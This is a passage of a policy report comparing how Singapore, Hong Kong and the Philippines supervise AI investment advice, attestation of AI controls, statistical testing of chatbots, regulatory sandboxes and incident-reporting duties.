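The checks continue after launch. In its consultation, MAS proposed that firms be able to suspend advice when they find an error or bias, and that a qualified human adviser review samples of completed transactions, according to OpenGov Asia. The SFC asks for much the same, along with a review at least once a year and records of each software version. Firms must keep records of suitability assessments for at least two years for exchange-traded products and seven years for others. Version records may be difficult to keep for a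 chatbot built on a supplier's model, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name.

MAS also relaxed some rules to help new firms, letting digital advisers without the usual track record in fund management serve ordinary investors if they met certain safeguards. According to finews.asia's *MAS Fine-Tunes Rules For Robo Advisers*, the safeguards included directors and senior managers with experience in fund management and technology, portfolios of simple funds, and an independent audit at the end of the first year of operation. The audit condition applied only to these new firms.

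Another concession let digital advisers skip some questions about clients' finances, such as their income and financial commitments, if they took steps to reduce the risk of unsuitable advice. This makes signing up quicker, but it weakens the suitability check on matters a human adviser would probably ask more about. For example, a customer with S$10,000 to invest and S$30,000 of credit card debt should almost certainly repay the debt first, but a tool that does not ask about debt cannot recommend this.

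### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC's circular of 12 November 2024 covers generative AI language models that licensed firms use in their regulated activities, whether the firm built, bought or downloaded the model. The circular generally treats using a model to give investors or clients "investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research" as high-risk, because a faulty output could mislead investors or lead a firm to recommend unsuitable products. ComplianceDirect (2024), a compliance company, reprinted the text.

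For high-risk uses, the firm must take four further measures. It must validate and monitor the model so that its factual accuracy is good enough for the particular use. A person must check each output for factual accuracy before the client receives it. The firm must test whether the model answers consistently when the same question is worded differently. For example, "I'm 60 and cautious" and "At 60, I don't like taking risks" should lead to similar advice. The firm must also tell clients in every interaction that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

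The requirement for human review contrasts oddly with the older Guidelines. A robo-adviser with a fixed algorithm may advise customers in Hong Kong without human involvement, as long as the firm tests and supervises it. If the firm replaces the algorithm with a language model, a person has to read each recommendation first, even if the new model gives better advice. This makes some sense because a firm can test a fixed algorithm far more thoroughly. But human review removes most of the cost advantage of automated advice, and a reviewer who checks only facts could approve an accurate description of an unsuitable fund. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) reported that the SFC may allow some flexibility on human review depending on the use.

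Firms planning a high-risk use must also follow existing rules that require them to notify the SFC of significant changes in their business or services. These rules don't require the SFC's approval, but it encourages firms to discuss their plans with it early, preferably during development. Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) expected the circular to influence other financial regulators because it was clear and practical. The circular took effect at once, but the SFC recognised that some firms might need time to update their policies and promised to be pragmatic in judging compliance.

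The 2024 circular is addressed to licensed corporations, such as brokers and fund managers. The HKMA supervises banks, and its August 2024 circular lists robo-advisers in wealth management among the possible uses of generative AI with customers, according to Mondaq's *HKMA enhanced consumer protection in the use of GenAI by authorized institutions*. A bank and a brokerage in the same group could therefore use the same model under different circulars. The brokerage would need a person to check each recommendation indefinitely, while the HKMA expects banks to keep a human in the loop only in the early stage.

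### Who covers advice in the Philippines

In the Philippines, the Securities and Exchange Commission covers advice on securities, including mutual funds. The BSP covers the unit investment trust funds that banks' trust departments manage, and the Insurance Commission covers insurance policies with an investment component. A mutual fund and a unit investment trust fund may look almost identical to a customer.

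The Philippine securities commission has suitability rules for brokers, and the BSP requires banks to assess whether a trust fund suits a client. The Financial Products and Services Consumer Protection Act of 2022, which all three Philippine authorities enforce, requires firms to consider whether a product is suitable and affordable. None of these authorities appears to have issued guidelines specifically for robo-advisers. The BSP's voluntary memorandum on AI applies to a bank's advice tool but is much more general than the texts from Singapore and Hong Kong.

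### Should I move my savings into this fund?

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether to move half of their savings into the bank's Asian share fund.

The chatbot might reply that the fund charges 1.5% a year and lost 22% in its worst year, while the savings account pays 1% and does not fall in value. This reply counts as information in all three places, even though the customer asked for an opinion. In Hong Kong, the facts must also be fair and balanced. If the chatbot mentioned only the fund's 18% gain last year, an examiner could reasonably see the reply as a recommendation.

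A bank's chatbot might instead reply, "This fund may suit someone with your risk rating. This is general information, not financial advice." The disclaimer contradicts the first sentence, which names a product and links it to the customer's circumstances. That link probably makes the reply advice in Singapore. In Hong Kong, the reply closely resembles one of the SFC's examples of a recommendation. A Philippine supervisor would probably see it as a recommendation too, but if the fund is a unit investment trust fund, the bank has to assess the customer's suitability before the sale whether or not the reply counts as a recommendation.

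A chatbot that goes further might answer, "Yes, move half of it today. Shall I place the order?" This is advice in all three jurisdictions, and if the customer agrees, the bank also carries out a trade.

| Reply | Singapore | Hong Kong | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, past losses and the savings rate | Information | Information, if fair and balanced | Information |
| "May suit someone with your risk rating", with a disclaimer | Probably advice | Recommendation | Probably a recommendation |
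| "Yes, move half of it today", with an offer to place the order | Advice, then dealing | Recommendation, then execution | Recommendation, then execution |

A bank that wants to avoid giving advice has to keep the chatbot to the kind of reply in the first row, whatever customers ask. Testing this with a single question isn't enough, because customers often rephrase a question when they don't get a straight answer, and a chatbot that gives only facts at first may offer an opinion on the fourth attempt.

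### How good the advice is

Researchers have tested language models' financial advice in several ways, with mixed results. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Christian Fieberg and colleagues asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk preference, home country, experience and other traits. The models generally took these differences into account, and the recommended portfolios' past performance was similar to that of professionally managed ones. Larger models responded better to risk preference. But the researchers supplied each investor's profile, most of which a real adviser has to find out.

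Takehiro Takayanagi and colleagues tested that part of the job in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study with 64 participants. The model often matched human advisers at drawing out what people wanted, but struggled when their wishes conflicted. When it misread someone's preferences, its advice had little effect or steered them towards unsuitable assets. Participants also judged the advice poorly, preferring and trusting an adviser with an extroverted manner even though it gave worse advice. This is a strong argument for placing the duty of suitability on the firm, since customers' satisfaction with advice may be a poor guide to its quality.

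*Biased Echoes* (2025), by Philipp Winder, Christian Hildebrand and Jochen Hartmann, reports four studies in which models' suggestions increased portfolio risk in five ways, including concentration in particular countries and industries, chasing recent trends, and higher costs. Instructions meant to reduce these biases worked only partly. In 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on money and other consumer matters, and its experts scored the tools between 55% and 71%. Two of the tools missed an error in one question, which gave the yearly allowance for tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000.

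All of these models are now old. Newer ones would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but it is less certain that they would be better at identifying what a customer has left out. None of the studies followed customers for years to see whether they ended up better off.

### When an agent advises and then trades

An agent that chooses a fund and buys it combines advice and execution, and the firm that runs it has the duties for both. In Hong Kong, the SFC generally treats automatic rebalancing, in which a robo-adviser buys and sells to restore an agreed mix of assets, as a recommendation. The firm can meet the suitability duty by keeping to the mix that the client agreed to. If a client chose 60% bonds and 40% shares, and shares have risen to 46% of a HK$500,000 account, the agent can sell HK$30,000 of shares and buy bonds without a new assessment. The firm has to check suitability again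 before the agent replaces the bond fund with one that lends to riskier companies.

The firm must also carry out orders promptly and on the best available terms. The SFC's Guidelines require it to tell clients when rebalancing happens and what it may cost, and to decide in advance how the algorithm will handle a major market event. These rules suit agents fairly well because they do not depend on someone approving each trade. Tan reported that Ravi Menon compared agents with portfolio managers and noted that a family office, which looks after a wealthy family's money, does not approve every trade an outside manager makes.

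If one firm runs the agent and another carries out its trades, the law can divide the duties between them. In Hong Kong, a broker that executes orders from a regulated adviser or manager does not have to repeat the checks on complex products if it has no direct contact with the client, the two firms have agreed in writing who is responsible, and the client knows about the arrangement. In Singapore, digital advisers may pass clients' orders for many products to a brokerage, according to Hamblin, but remain responsible for their own advice.

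This division fails when a customer's own AI agent sends the order, because there may be no regulated adviser behind it. A Hong Kong broker would probably treat the order as the customer's own choice. It would have to check suitability if the product were complex, but not if the agent put all the customer's savings into one listed company's shares. The agent's maker might need a licence if its product recommends particular investments, even if it has no office in Hong Kong. The SFC has stated that an overseas operator may need one if it actively markets regulated services to the Hong Kong public.

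## Attestation, audit and supervised trials

Suitability rules, fairness tests and human review only protect customers if firms apply them. A supervisor cannot check every chatbot and agent itself, so it relies partly on what others tell it. An attestation is a signed statement to a supervisor, by a named responsible person or an independent assessor, that specified controls exist and work. For example, a bank's chief risk officer might sign a statement that the bank tested its mortgage chatbot before launch and that staff can switch it off within five minutes. The signature identifies whom the supervisor can contact if the switch doesn't work.

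### How attestation differs from other checks

The table distinguishes attestation, audit and certification by who makes the judgement and what they look at. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

| Check | Who judges | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The firm's own staff | Answers to a list of questions | Staff may grade the firm generously |
| Attestation | The person who signs | Whatever the signer looked at, unless the supervisor sets a minimum | The signer may have looked at very little |
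| Independent audit | Someone who did not build or run the system | Documents, interviews and tests of a sample | The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor |
| Product certification | A certifying body | Tests against a published standard | The certificate may not cover later versions or unusual uses |
| Supervisor's examination | The supervisor's staff | Anything they ask to see | Examiners are few and visits are rare |

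The categories can overlap. A self-assessment becomes an attestation if a named manager signs it and vouches for its accuracy. An audit also produces an attestation if the auditor signs a conclusion for the supervisor.

Certificates may cover less than customers assume. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, so a bank could meet it and still have a chatbot that misquotes a fee.

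### What the three authorities require

None of the three authorities appears to require an attestation specific to AI. The HKMA's circulars make the board and senior management accountable for AI but do not require them to send the HKMA a signed statement. The BSP's memorandum on AI is voluntary, and published summaries of its principles mention no certificate. Accounts of MAS's final Guidelines describe oversight, risk ratings and life cycle controls but mention no statement that a manager must sign.

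The closest existing duty is a Philippine rule on disputed payments. On 24 June 2026, the same day as its AI memorandum, the BSP issued rules for firms that temporarily hold money a customer may have lost to a scam. According to DivinaLaw's *BSP Memorandum No. M-2026-029* (2026), any firm that held such funds must send the BSP a notarized certification, within 30 days of the end of the year, that it had adequate risk management systems and controls when it held the money. The certification is sent by email, and the subject line must include the date the firm's president, or an officer of equal rank, approved it.

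These rules are not about AI, but banks commonly use it to spot suspicious transfers. If a model chooses which transfers to hold, the president is probably also vouching for the controls around that model. A notary can confirm who signed but not whether the model works.

The BSP's *Circular No. 1232* (2026) also requires firms with moderate or complex technology, and any others the BSP picks, to submit a cybersecurity self-assessment by 31 March each year. The assessment places a firm's controls in one of four tiers. At "Foundational", risk assessments are ad hoc and governance is informal. At "Established", the firm has approved policies and baseline protection, but applies them unevenly across its business. A "Managed" firm regularly tests whether its controls work, and an "Optimized" one also uses predictive indicators and adapts to new threats. The BSP expects firms with complex technology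 to reach one of the top two tiers.

While the circular was still a draft, the BSP explained that the self-assessment would let firms measure their maturity against established practices and plan how to reach a target level, according to BusinessWorld's *Cybersecurity self-assessment for banks, nonbanks proposed by BSP*. The BSP sets each firm's tier itself, using the self-assessment and its other supervisory work. Its reporting platform also helps it check the firm's answers. Central Banking's *Cyber Resilience Initiative* describes dashboards that show the maturity of each firm and of the whole industry, which the BSP can combine with incident reports to decide where to hold a virtual examination. The combined data could also reveal a bank that rates its controls highly but has frequent outages.

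RegAlert lists the instructions for submitting the assessment under 1 October 2026. The first submissions were due 60 days after the instructions came out, so firms should have filed them by about 30 November. The circular does not mention AI. Cyber controls can help stop an attacker from hijacking a chatbot, but a secure chatbot can still give customers a made-up interest rate.

For banks, the self-assessment is close to an attestation. The BSP's *Circular No. 1231* (2026) requires a bank's president or chief executive, or another senior officer designated by the board, to sign its reports to the BSP unless the rules state otherwise. A report with the wrong signature does not count as submitted. The circular applies only to banks, so an electronic wallet company might submit the same self-assessment without such a signature.

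The fines for late or faulty reports are small. A bank with more than ₱400 billion in assets pays ₱10,000 a day for a report that is late or fails the BSP's standards. If the BSP accepts a report and later finds errors in it, the daily fine starts only if the bank misses the deadline for correcting them. A large bank that overstated its cyber defences could therefore avoid the fine by correcting its report on time. The BSP can also impose non-monetary sanctions on the bank and its officers, which are likely to worry a bank's president more than the fine.

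Hong Kong's nearest equivalent is the Cyber Resilience Assessment Framework, which the HKMA introduced in 2016 and revised in 2020. A bank rates its exposure to cyberattacks and compares its controls with the level required for that rating. Banks with medium or high exposure must also have testers simulate a realistic attack. This makes the result more credible than a questionnaire because it shows whether the testers can get in.

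MAS relies more on direct rules. Its Notice on Cyber Hygiene requires firms to take basic measures, such as fixing known security flaws and protecting important accounts with more than a password. MAS's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since 2021, call for firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their main functions. MAS can thus find the manager responsible for a faulty chatbot without a signature on file. MAS also requires some new digital advisers to be audited after their first year, which is closer to an outside check on a customer-facing system but covers few firms.

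### What a signer could rely on

A manager who had to sign a statement about a chatbot would first need to know what good controls look like. Singapore has the most material on this, starting with MAS's 2024 review of how banks manage AI.

According to Clifford Chance (2025), MAS found that banks had set up forums where risk, legal, technology, audit and business staff coordinated their oversight of AI. Most banks had updated their policies to keep pace with AI, and several had gathered them into one central guide. Mondaq reported that MAS considered it good practice for independent reviewers to validate AI rated as higher risk before launch. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* listed peer review as an alternative, depending on the risk, along with checks just before deployment, monitoring afterwards and proper change management.

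A signer could use these findings to show that the bank's practices are normal. They are weaker evidence that the practices work, because MAS described what banks were doing without running a controlled comparison of chatbots with and without independent validation. The review is also least detailed on the topics most relevant to many chatbots. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* has about seven pages on generative AI and about one on third-party AI.

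The industry consortium's toolkit of March 2026 is more practical. It came out of the second phase of Project MindForge, which MAS launched in mid-2023. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a handbook whose four parts match those of MAS's draft Guidelines, and a supplement in which firms recount their own experiences. A manager rating the risk of a refund agent could look up how another firm approached a similar problem.

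MAS expects the handbook to be updated to reflect maturing AI use and MAS's supervisory expectations. This gives the handbook more weight than most industry papers, since an examiner may reasonably ask a bank that ignored it what the bank did instead. But the handbook appeared more than six months before the final Guidelines, so a signer should check that the two still match. MAS also plans a working group to develop ways of managing the risks of newer technologies such as agents, which suggests that the handbook's parts on agents are the least settled.

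Four days after the toolkit came out, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, the controls that keep a system's inputs and outputs within limits. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers both documents. The handbook includes two case studies and a spreadsheet of guardrails arranged by life-cycle stage. The spreadsheet helps a signer notice what is missing, such as a filter that catches account numbers before they appear in a reply.

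The association also has a standard audit for companies that provide outsourced services to banks. An external auditor examines the provider's controls against a common list, and the provider can give the report to all its bank customers. A similar audit could work for suppliers of language models, so that a small bank would not have to inspect a large technology company by itself.

All these documents are most useful when the signed statement is specific. A good statement would name the chatbot and its version, the team that validated it, the number of test questions and wrong answers, and the date on which staff last tested the off switch. An examiner could check each of those details in an afternoon, whereas a general statement such as "The bank has appropriate controls over its AI systems" is nearly impossible to prove false.

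### How much testing a claim needs

If a bank wants to attest that its chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer less than once in 1,000 replies, about 3,000 tests without such an answer would support the claim, whether or not human reviewers do the checking. If the true rate were one in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no seriously wrong answers in 3,000 independent tests.

If the chatbot fails with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance that it passes n questions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bank looks for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

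(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The bank can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below | Failures that could remain in a million chats |
|---|---|---|
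| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The last column shows an upper limit, and the real number may be much lower. But a bank that handles a million chats a month and has run 3,000 tests without finding a serious error cannot rule out 1,000 serious errors a month. If that many occurred and 2% of the affected customers acted on the wrong answer, 20 people would be worse off every month, even though the attestation was honest.

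With one error in 3,000 tests, the bank can claim only an error rate below about one in 630. To get back to one in 1,000, it would need roughly 4,750 tests with only one error. If the bank fixes the error and tests again, it needs new questions, because it has now adjusted the chatbot to the old ones and repeating them would prove very little.

Good systems can also fail the test. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 replies has half the error rate the bank claims, but it has only about a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error. A bank in this position may be tempted to make the questions easier, so supervisors should ask who wrote the questions as well as how many there were.

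The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If a bank writes 100 questions and has a language model reword each one 30 times, it has 3,000 prompts. But a chatbot that gets one wording wrong will probably get many of the others wrong too. If it always gets all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong, the bank has effectively run 100 tests and can claim only a failure rate below 3%.

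The test questions must also resemble what customers ask. If a chatbot correctly answers polite questions about branch hours, the bank learns little about how the chatbot will handle a worried customer who types half a sentence in two languages, and nothing about how it will handle a fraudster trying to trick it.

Agents need higher accuracy still, because errors accumulate over a task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20), if nothing corrects its errors. For 99% of such tasks to be free of errors, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or all but one time in 2,000. Showing this by testing individual steps takes about 6,000 tests without an error.

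Alternatively, the bank can run about 300 complete tasks without an error. At 20 steps each, this is also 6,000 steps, but complete tasks are better evidence because they can reveal errors that carry over from one step to the next. For example, an agent might pass separate tests of reading payslips and filling in forms, but put the yearly income in the box for monthly income when it does both.

### What supervised trials have shown

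A trial lets a supervisor see how a system behaves instead of reading a statement about it. The HKMA has run the most relevant trials with Cyberport, a technology park owned by the Hong Kong government. They chose 15 use cases from more than 40 proposals for the first round of the generative AI sandbox, involving ten banks and four technology companies as partners. The banks developed and tested their systems on Cyberport's computers during 2025, and the HKMA gave them feedback.

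The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), published when the round ended in October, lists the criteria for choosing proposals: innovation, technical complexity, likely contribution to the industry and fair use of the shared computers. Possible harm to customers was not among them, so the sandbox may well have missed the riskiest systems. Of seven example use cases, only two dealt with customers: a banking chatbot and an AI adviser for financial knowledge.

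The banks tested their systems in different ways. One trained a small model to find investment opportunities in the news and compared successive versions on 500 articles, using a larger language model as the judge. The judge rated the third version above the second in about 70% of cases. This result shows that the model improved, but not that its suggestions were good enough to act on. Using one model to judge another makes large tests practical, which matters if a bank needs 3,000 of them. But the judge may share the tested model's mistakes, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

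Another bank trained a model on 1,000 examples to write reports on possible money laundering. Its scores for similarity to reports written by experts rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores measure overlapping words, so an otherwise perfect report that named the wrong account would still score highly.

A third bank tested its chatbot for bias with pairs of questions that differed in one trait, such as gender or nationality. It masked the trait in the answers, then compared the answers for wording, meaning, clarity and tone. The bank assessed more than 500 results and named five sensitive traits. If it divided the results evenly, it had about 100 for each trait, which is enough to find a large bias but not a small one. The HKMA described the method in detail but did not publish the findings.

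One suggested remedy for bias, rewording questions before the model sees them, calls for some caution. A filter could change a question about whether a product suits "an elderly retiree" into one about "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". The new wording does not mention age, but it implies that every old person is cautious and lives on a fixed income. A wealthy 70-year-old who likes taking risks would get unsuitable advice.

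The most useful findings are the problems the banks ran into. One bank's model was supposed to answer "not sure" when it couldn't tell whether two records referred to the same person, but it did this badly because it had seen few ambiguous examples. The bank added a threshold that sent doubtful cases to staff, and used their decisions to improve the model. Another bank discovered that product names in its training data made the model less accurate, so it replaced them with placeholders and filled in the real names from a database. Signed statements that the models had passed validation would probably have mentioned neither problem, leaving other banks to discover them for themselves.

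The published results are mostly about efficiency and satisfaction. Banks reported that preparing suspicious transaction reports took 30% to 80% less time, and that processing a memo took about five minutes instead of a day. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably. These are the banks' own figures, and users can rate an inaccurate answer favourably. The list of outcomes omits how often chatbots misinformed users, although the HKMA gives the hallucination rate as an example of what banks should measure.

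Later rounds have moved towards putting systems into use. The second round, whose 27 use cases the HKMA announced in 2025, added workshops that bring banks and technology companies together early, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating A.I. Innovation*. In August 2026 the HKMA and Hong Kong's securities, insurance and pensions authorities announced the first round of a wider programme. It includes 36 use cases from nearly 100 proposals, with 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, according to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*.

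This round focuses on AI agents, including ones that sign up customers, make payments and handle insurance claims. It will also test whether one AI system can oversee another's actions as they happen. The trials were due to start later in 2026, so there are no results yet. Involving four authorities should help with advice tools that fall under more than one of them.

The Philippines has a more general regulatory sandbox, set up by BSP Circular No. 1153 of 2022, in which firms can try new financial products with real customers for a limited time, under conditions that the BSP sets. It covers innovation of any kind, so a bank could propose an AI agent, but the BSP did not design it specifically for agents. MAS has had a similar sandbox since 2016 and also plans trials of agents that use programmable money.

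A live trial can produce much more evidence than a test before launch. If 2,000 customers each ask an assistant five questions a month for three months, the bank collects 30,000 real questions. If none of the answers contains a serious error, the bank could claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, but only if someone checks every answer. A bank that cites a trial should also state its limits. The participants are volunteers, and the bank's best engineers are likely to be watching. A payment agent that behaves well with 2,000 customers may also attract far more fraudsters once it has two million.

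### Whether a signature makes systems safer

The main argument for attestation is that it makes one person responsible for a system that many people built. A bank's chatbot may involve a supplier, a data team, a product manager and a compliance officer, each of whom can assume that someone else tested it. A manager who has to sign will probably ask them for proof of testing, and may ask each to sign for their own part. If this reveals that nobody has tested the chatbot in Tamil, the attestation has been useful before the supervisor receives it.

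The signature also lets the supervisor penalise a firm for a false statement, as well as for the failure it concealed. New York's Department of Financial Services requires firms to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. In 2021 it fined the broker National Securities Corporation US$3 million, partly for certifying compliance when it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

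Research on financial attestations is less encouraging. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, American regulators ordered the heads of large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Beverly Hirtle, 2006) found that banking groups' share prices rose when their chief executives did so, suggesting that investors learned something from the signatures. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, 2007) studied large companies more generally and found no such effect. The difference might be because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to assess. If so, a signature about a bank's AI would be somewhat more informative than one about a shop's.

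Companies' statements about their own internal controls can be unreliable. Sarah Rice and David Weber's *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) studied American companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, and found that only a minority had admitted the weaknesses at the time. Companies have the same reason to overlook weaknesses in their AI controls, and the evidence is harder to interpret than a set of accounts.

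An independent audit does not automatically solve this problem, because the firm usually pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo et al. (2013) tested a remedy with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. A financial supervisor could copy this arrangement by choosing the auditor for a bank's payment agent and billing the bank.

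The usual objection to attestation is that it becomes a box to tick. Kaspersky, which sells cybersecurity products, urged Philippine banks not to treat the BSP's new self-assessment that way, in the Daily Guardian's *BSP cyber rules push banks past compliance*. Kaspersky has a commercial interest in banks doing more, but the risk is real, particularly if a firm has to fill in several similar forms. In its reply to MAS's draft Guidelines, ASIFMA (2026) warned against "parallel, duplicative processes" and wanted MAS to rely on its existing technology risk framework. A separate AI attestation on top of a cyber self-assessment could easily duplicate work in this way.

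New York has reduced the temptation to certify compliance as a formality. Since 2024, firms there have had to file either a certificate of compliance or a written acknowledgement of non-compliance that details the gaps. The chief executive and the head of information security must sign either document. Managers who can report a gap honestly have less reason to hide it, but the acknowledgement works only if supervisors treat it more leniently than a false certificate.

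Accounts cover a year that has already ended, but a chatbot can change after a manager attests that it is safe. A statement that it was safe on 31 March may be out of date by June if the supplier has replaced the model, the bank has rewritten its instructions or someone has given it access to payments. A supervisor could require a new attestation after each change, but if the bank changes something every week, the manager would soon sign the attestations without reading them.

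The BSP's certificate on disputed funds suggests a better form of attestation, because firms certify the state of their controls at the time they held the money. A bank's yearly AI attestation could likewise cover the past year, with the manager stating that every version of the agent had passed the agreed tests before customers used it and listing any exceptions. A later change to the agent would not make this statement out of date. To sign it honestly, the manager would need records of which version ran on each day and what it was allowed to do.

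## Incident reporting

A yearly attestation comes too late when a supervisor needs to know about a failed control within hours. Firms file an incident report to notify the supervisor, within a fixed time, that a system failed or caused harm. MAS, the HKMA and the BSP all expect such reports about technology failures and cyberattacks. But they wrote their rules with outages and break-ins in mind, and an AI system can harm thousands of customers without an outage or a break-in.

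### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty covers which events a firm must report (such as a payment system outage), how long it has to report them and when that period starts, what the report must contain, and how the supervisor uses it. The firm usually reports the few facts it has first and explains the cause later.

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter more than its length. A two-hour deadline that runs from the start of a fault may pass before anyone notices the fault, but one that runs from discovery can be met three weeks after the fault began. In the United States, bank supervisors first proposed a 36-hour deadline starting when a bank "believes in good faith" that an incident occurred, according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021). Their final rule counts from when the bank determines that one occurred, which is easier to date.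 The supervisors intended the notice as an early alert, so it can be short.

Supervisors use incident reports in several ways. The BSP wants quick notice so that it can warn other banks about an attack, according to the Inquirer's *BSP orders banks to report cyberhacks, service disruptions within 2 hours*. The HKMA once wrote to financial firms about testing and monitoring their payment systems because of "a few payment-related operational incidents", according to QA Financial's *Hong Kong regulator urges better testing for payments*. Supervisors also act against the firm concerned. After repeated outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, MAS barred it in November 2023 from making non-essential technology changes for six months.

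A customer complaint depends on someone noticing a problem, usually with their own account. An incident report comes from the firm and should cover everyone affected, including people who don't know that anything went wrong. Public disclosure helps customers protect themselves, but it can also hurt the firm, which gives the firm a reason to withhold it. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018) studied cyberattacks on American companies and found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month an attack came to light if the company had withheld it, compared with 0.7% if the company had disclosed it. They concluded that companies tend to withhold the more serious attacks. A confidential report to a supervisor harms the firm less, so supervisors can more easily require it quickly.

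### The duties in Singapore, Hong Kong and the Philippines

MAS's binding Notices on Technology Risk Management, first issued in 2013 and reissued in May 2024, require a firm to notify MAS within one hour of discovering a "relevant incident". The firm must also submit a root cause analysis within 14 days, unless MAS allows longer.

PwC's *Technology Risk Management* (2013) defines a critical system as one whose failure would significantly disrupt the firm's operations or materially affect its service to customers. A system malfunction is the failure of a critical system, and an IT security incident involves a security breach, such as hacking. Either is "relevant" if it has a severe and widespread impact on the firm's operations or materially affects its service to customers. Linklaters' *Implementation of the Technology and Cyber Risk Measures for DPT Services* describes the same reporting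 trigger and deadlines for the cryptocurrency payment firms that MAS brought under the rules in 2024.

*Cybersecurity 2026* (Lim, Alfred and colleagues, 2026) says the second report covers the incident's cause and impact. Since 1 February 2026, firms have had to file through an online platform, using a template that draws on the Financial Stability Board's international format, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). A shared format should help a bank that has to report one outage to several countries. Regulation Asia's news page *Monetary Authority of Singapore* also mentions a mandatory report after 24 hours, under a headline about fund managers and trust firms. The technology notices may not be the only rules that trigger a report, because RegAlert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Singapore* lists separate MAS documents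 from December 2024 on data breaches and "events of significant impact".

MAS originally proposed that firms report every IT security incident within 30 minutes, PwC noted. The final version limited the duty to serious incidents and gave firms an hour, counted from when they establish that an incident is serious enough to meet the criteria.

MAS is revising the notices. In proposals open for comment until 31 July 2026, it proposed that firms set up procedures for preserving evidence, informing customers and promptly telling senior managers about incidents. It also proposed to count "any partial or intermittent disruption" towards each critical system's yearly limit of four hours' unscheduled downtime, according to Rajah & Tann's *MAS Proposes Amendments to Notices on Technology Risk Management*. MAS attributed past incidents partly to poor change management and late detection.

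The industry association ASIFMA (2026) feared that firms would report many low-impact incidents. Its members opposed the one-hour notice, which they said could produce premature or inaccurate reports, and pointed to 24-hour limits in the EU and Britain. They wanted the reporting period to begin only once a firm had judged an incident to be material. If MAS still interprets discovery as PwC described it, firms already have much of what they asked for.

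The HKMA has not set a reporting deadline in hours. According to RPC's *Cyber incident reporting obligations*, a bank that becomes aware of a "significant incident", an IT-related fraud or a major security breach should notify the HKMA immediately with whatever information it has, and must not wait until it has fixed the problem. This expectation comes from the HKMA's supervisory manual and a circular of 22 June 2010. In a later circular reproduced by RegAlert, the HKMA reminded banks to notify affected customers and to consider whether other banks' customers might be affected.

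Some Hong Kong banks must also report incidents under the city's critical infrastructure law, in force since January 2026. Designated operators must notify a separate commissioner of computer security incidents within 12 hours if these threaten an essential service and within 48 hours otherwise. An operator can give the first notice by telephone but must then submit the official form within 48 hours, according to the Hong Kong law firm Tanner De Witt. A designated bank whose payment system is hacked must therefore report to two authorities on different schedules.

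BSP Circular No. 1019, dated 31 October 2018, covers major cyber-related incidents and disruptions of financial services and operations. It cut the deadline for reporting them from ten days to two hours after discovery (Chipongian, 2018). Firms must file a follow-up report within 24 hours, which covers how and when they detected the incident, its impact and the first remedies, according to the Inquirer's *BSP tightens rules on bank cyberhacks*. Circular No. 1193 also refers to separate reports on operational-risk events and reputational-risk events, neither of which needs to involve a cyberattack. Firms also make separate periodic filings, such as the annual IT profile, which Circular No. 1232 requires within 25 days of the year's end.

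| | MAS | HKMA | BSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failure of a critical system or an IT security incident, if the effect on operations is severe and widespread or the effect on customer service is material | Significant incident, IT-related fraud or major security breach | Major cyber-related incident, or disruption of financial services and operations |
| First notice | One hour from discovery | Immediately on becoming aware | Two hours from discovery |
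| Next report | Root cause and impact within 14 days | Further details as the bank learns them | Detection, impact and first remedies within 24 hours |
| Force | Binding | Supervisory expectation | Binding |

### What the AI documents of 2026 add

None of the three authorities appears to have added a reporting duty specific to AI incidents. Accounts of MAS's AI Guidelines describe monitoring and contingency plans but no new requirement to notify MAS. According to Fintech News Singapore, the SAFR framework for agents covers what a firm records when an agent makes a consequential decision. Such a log would make an incident much easier to reconstruct, but the firm need not share it with the supervisor unless a rule requires it to.

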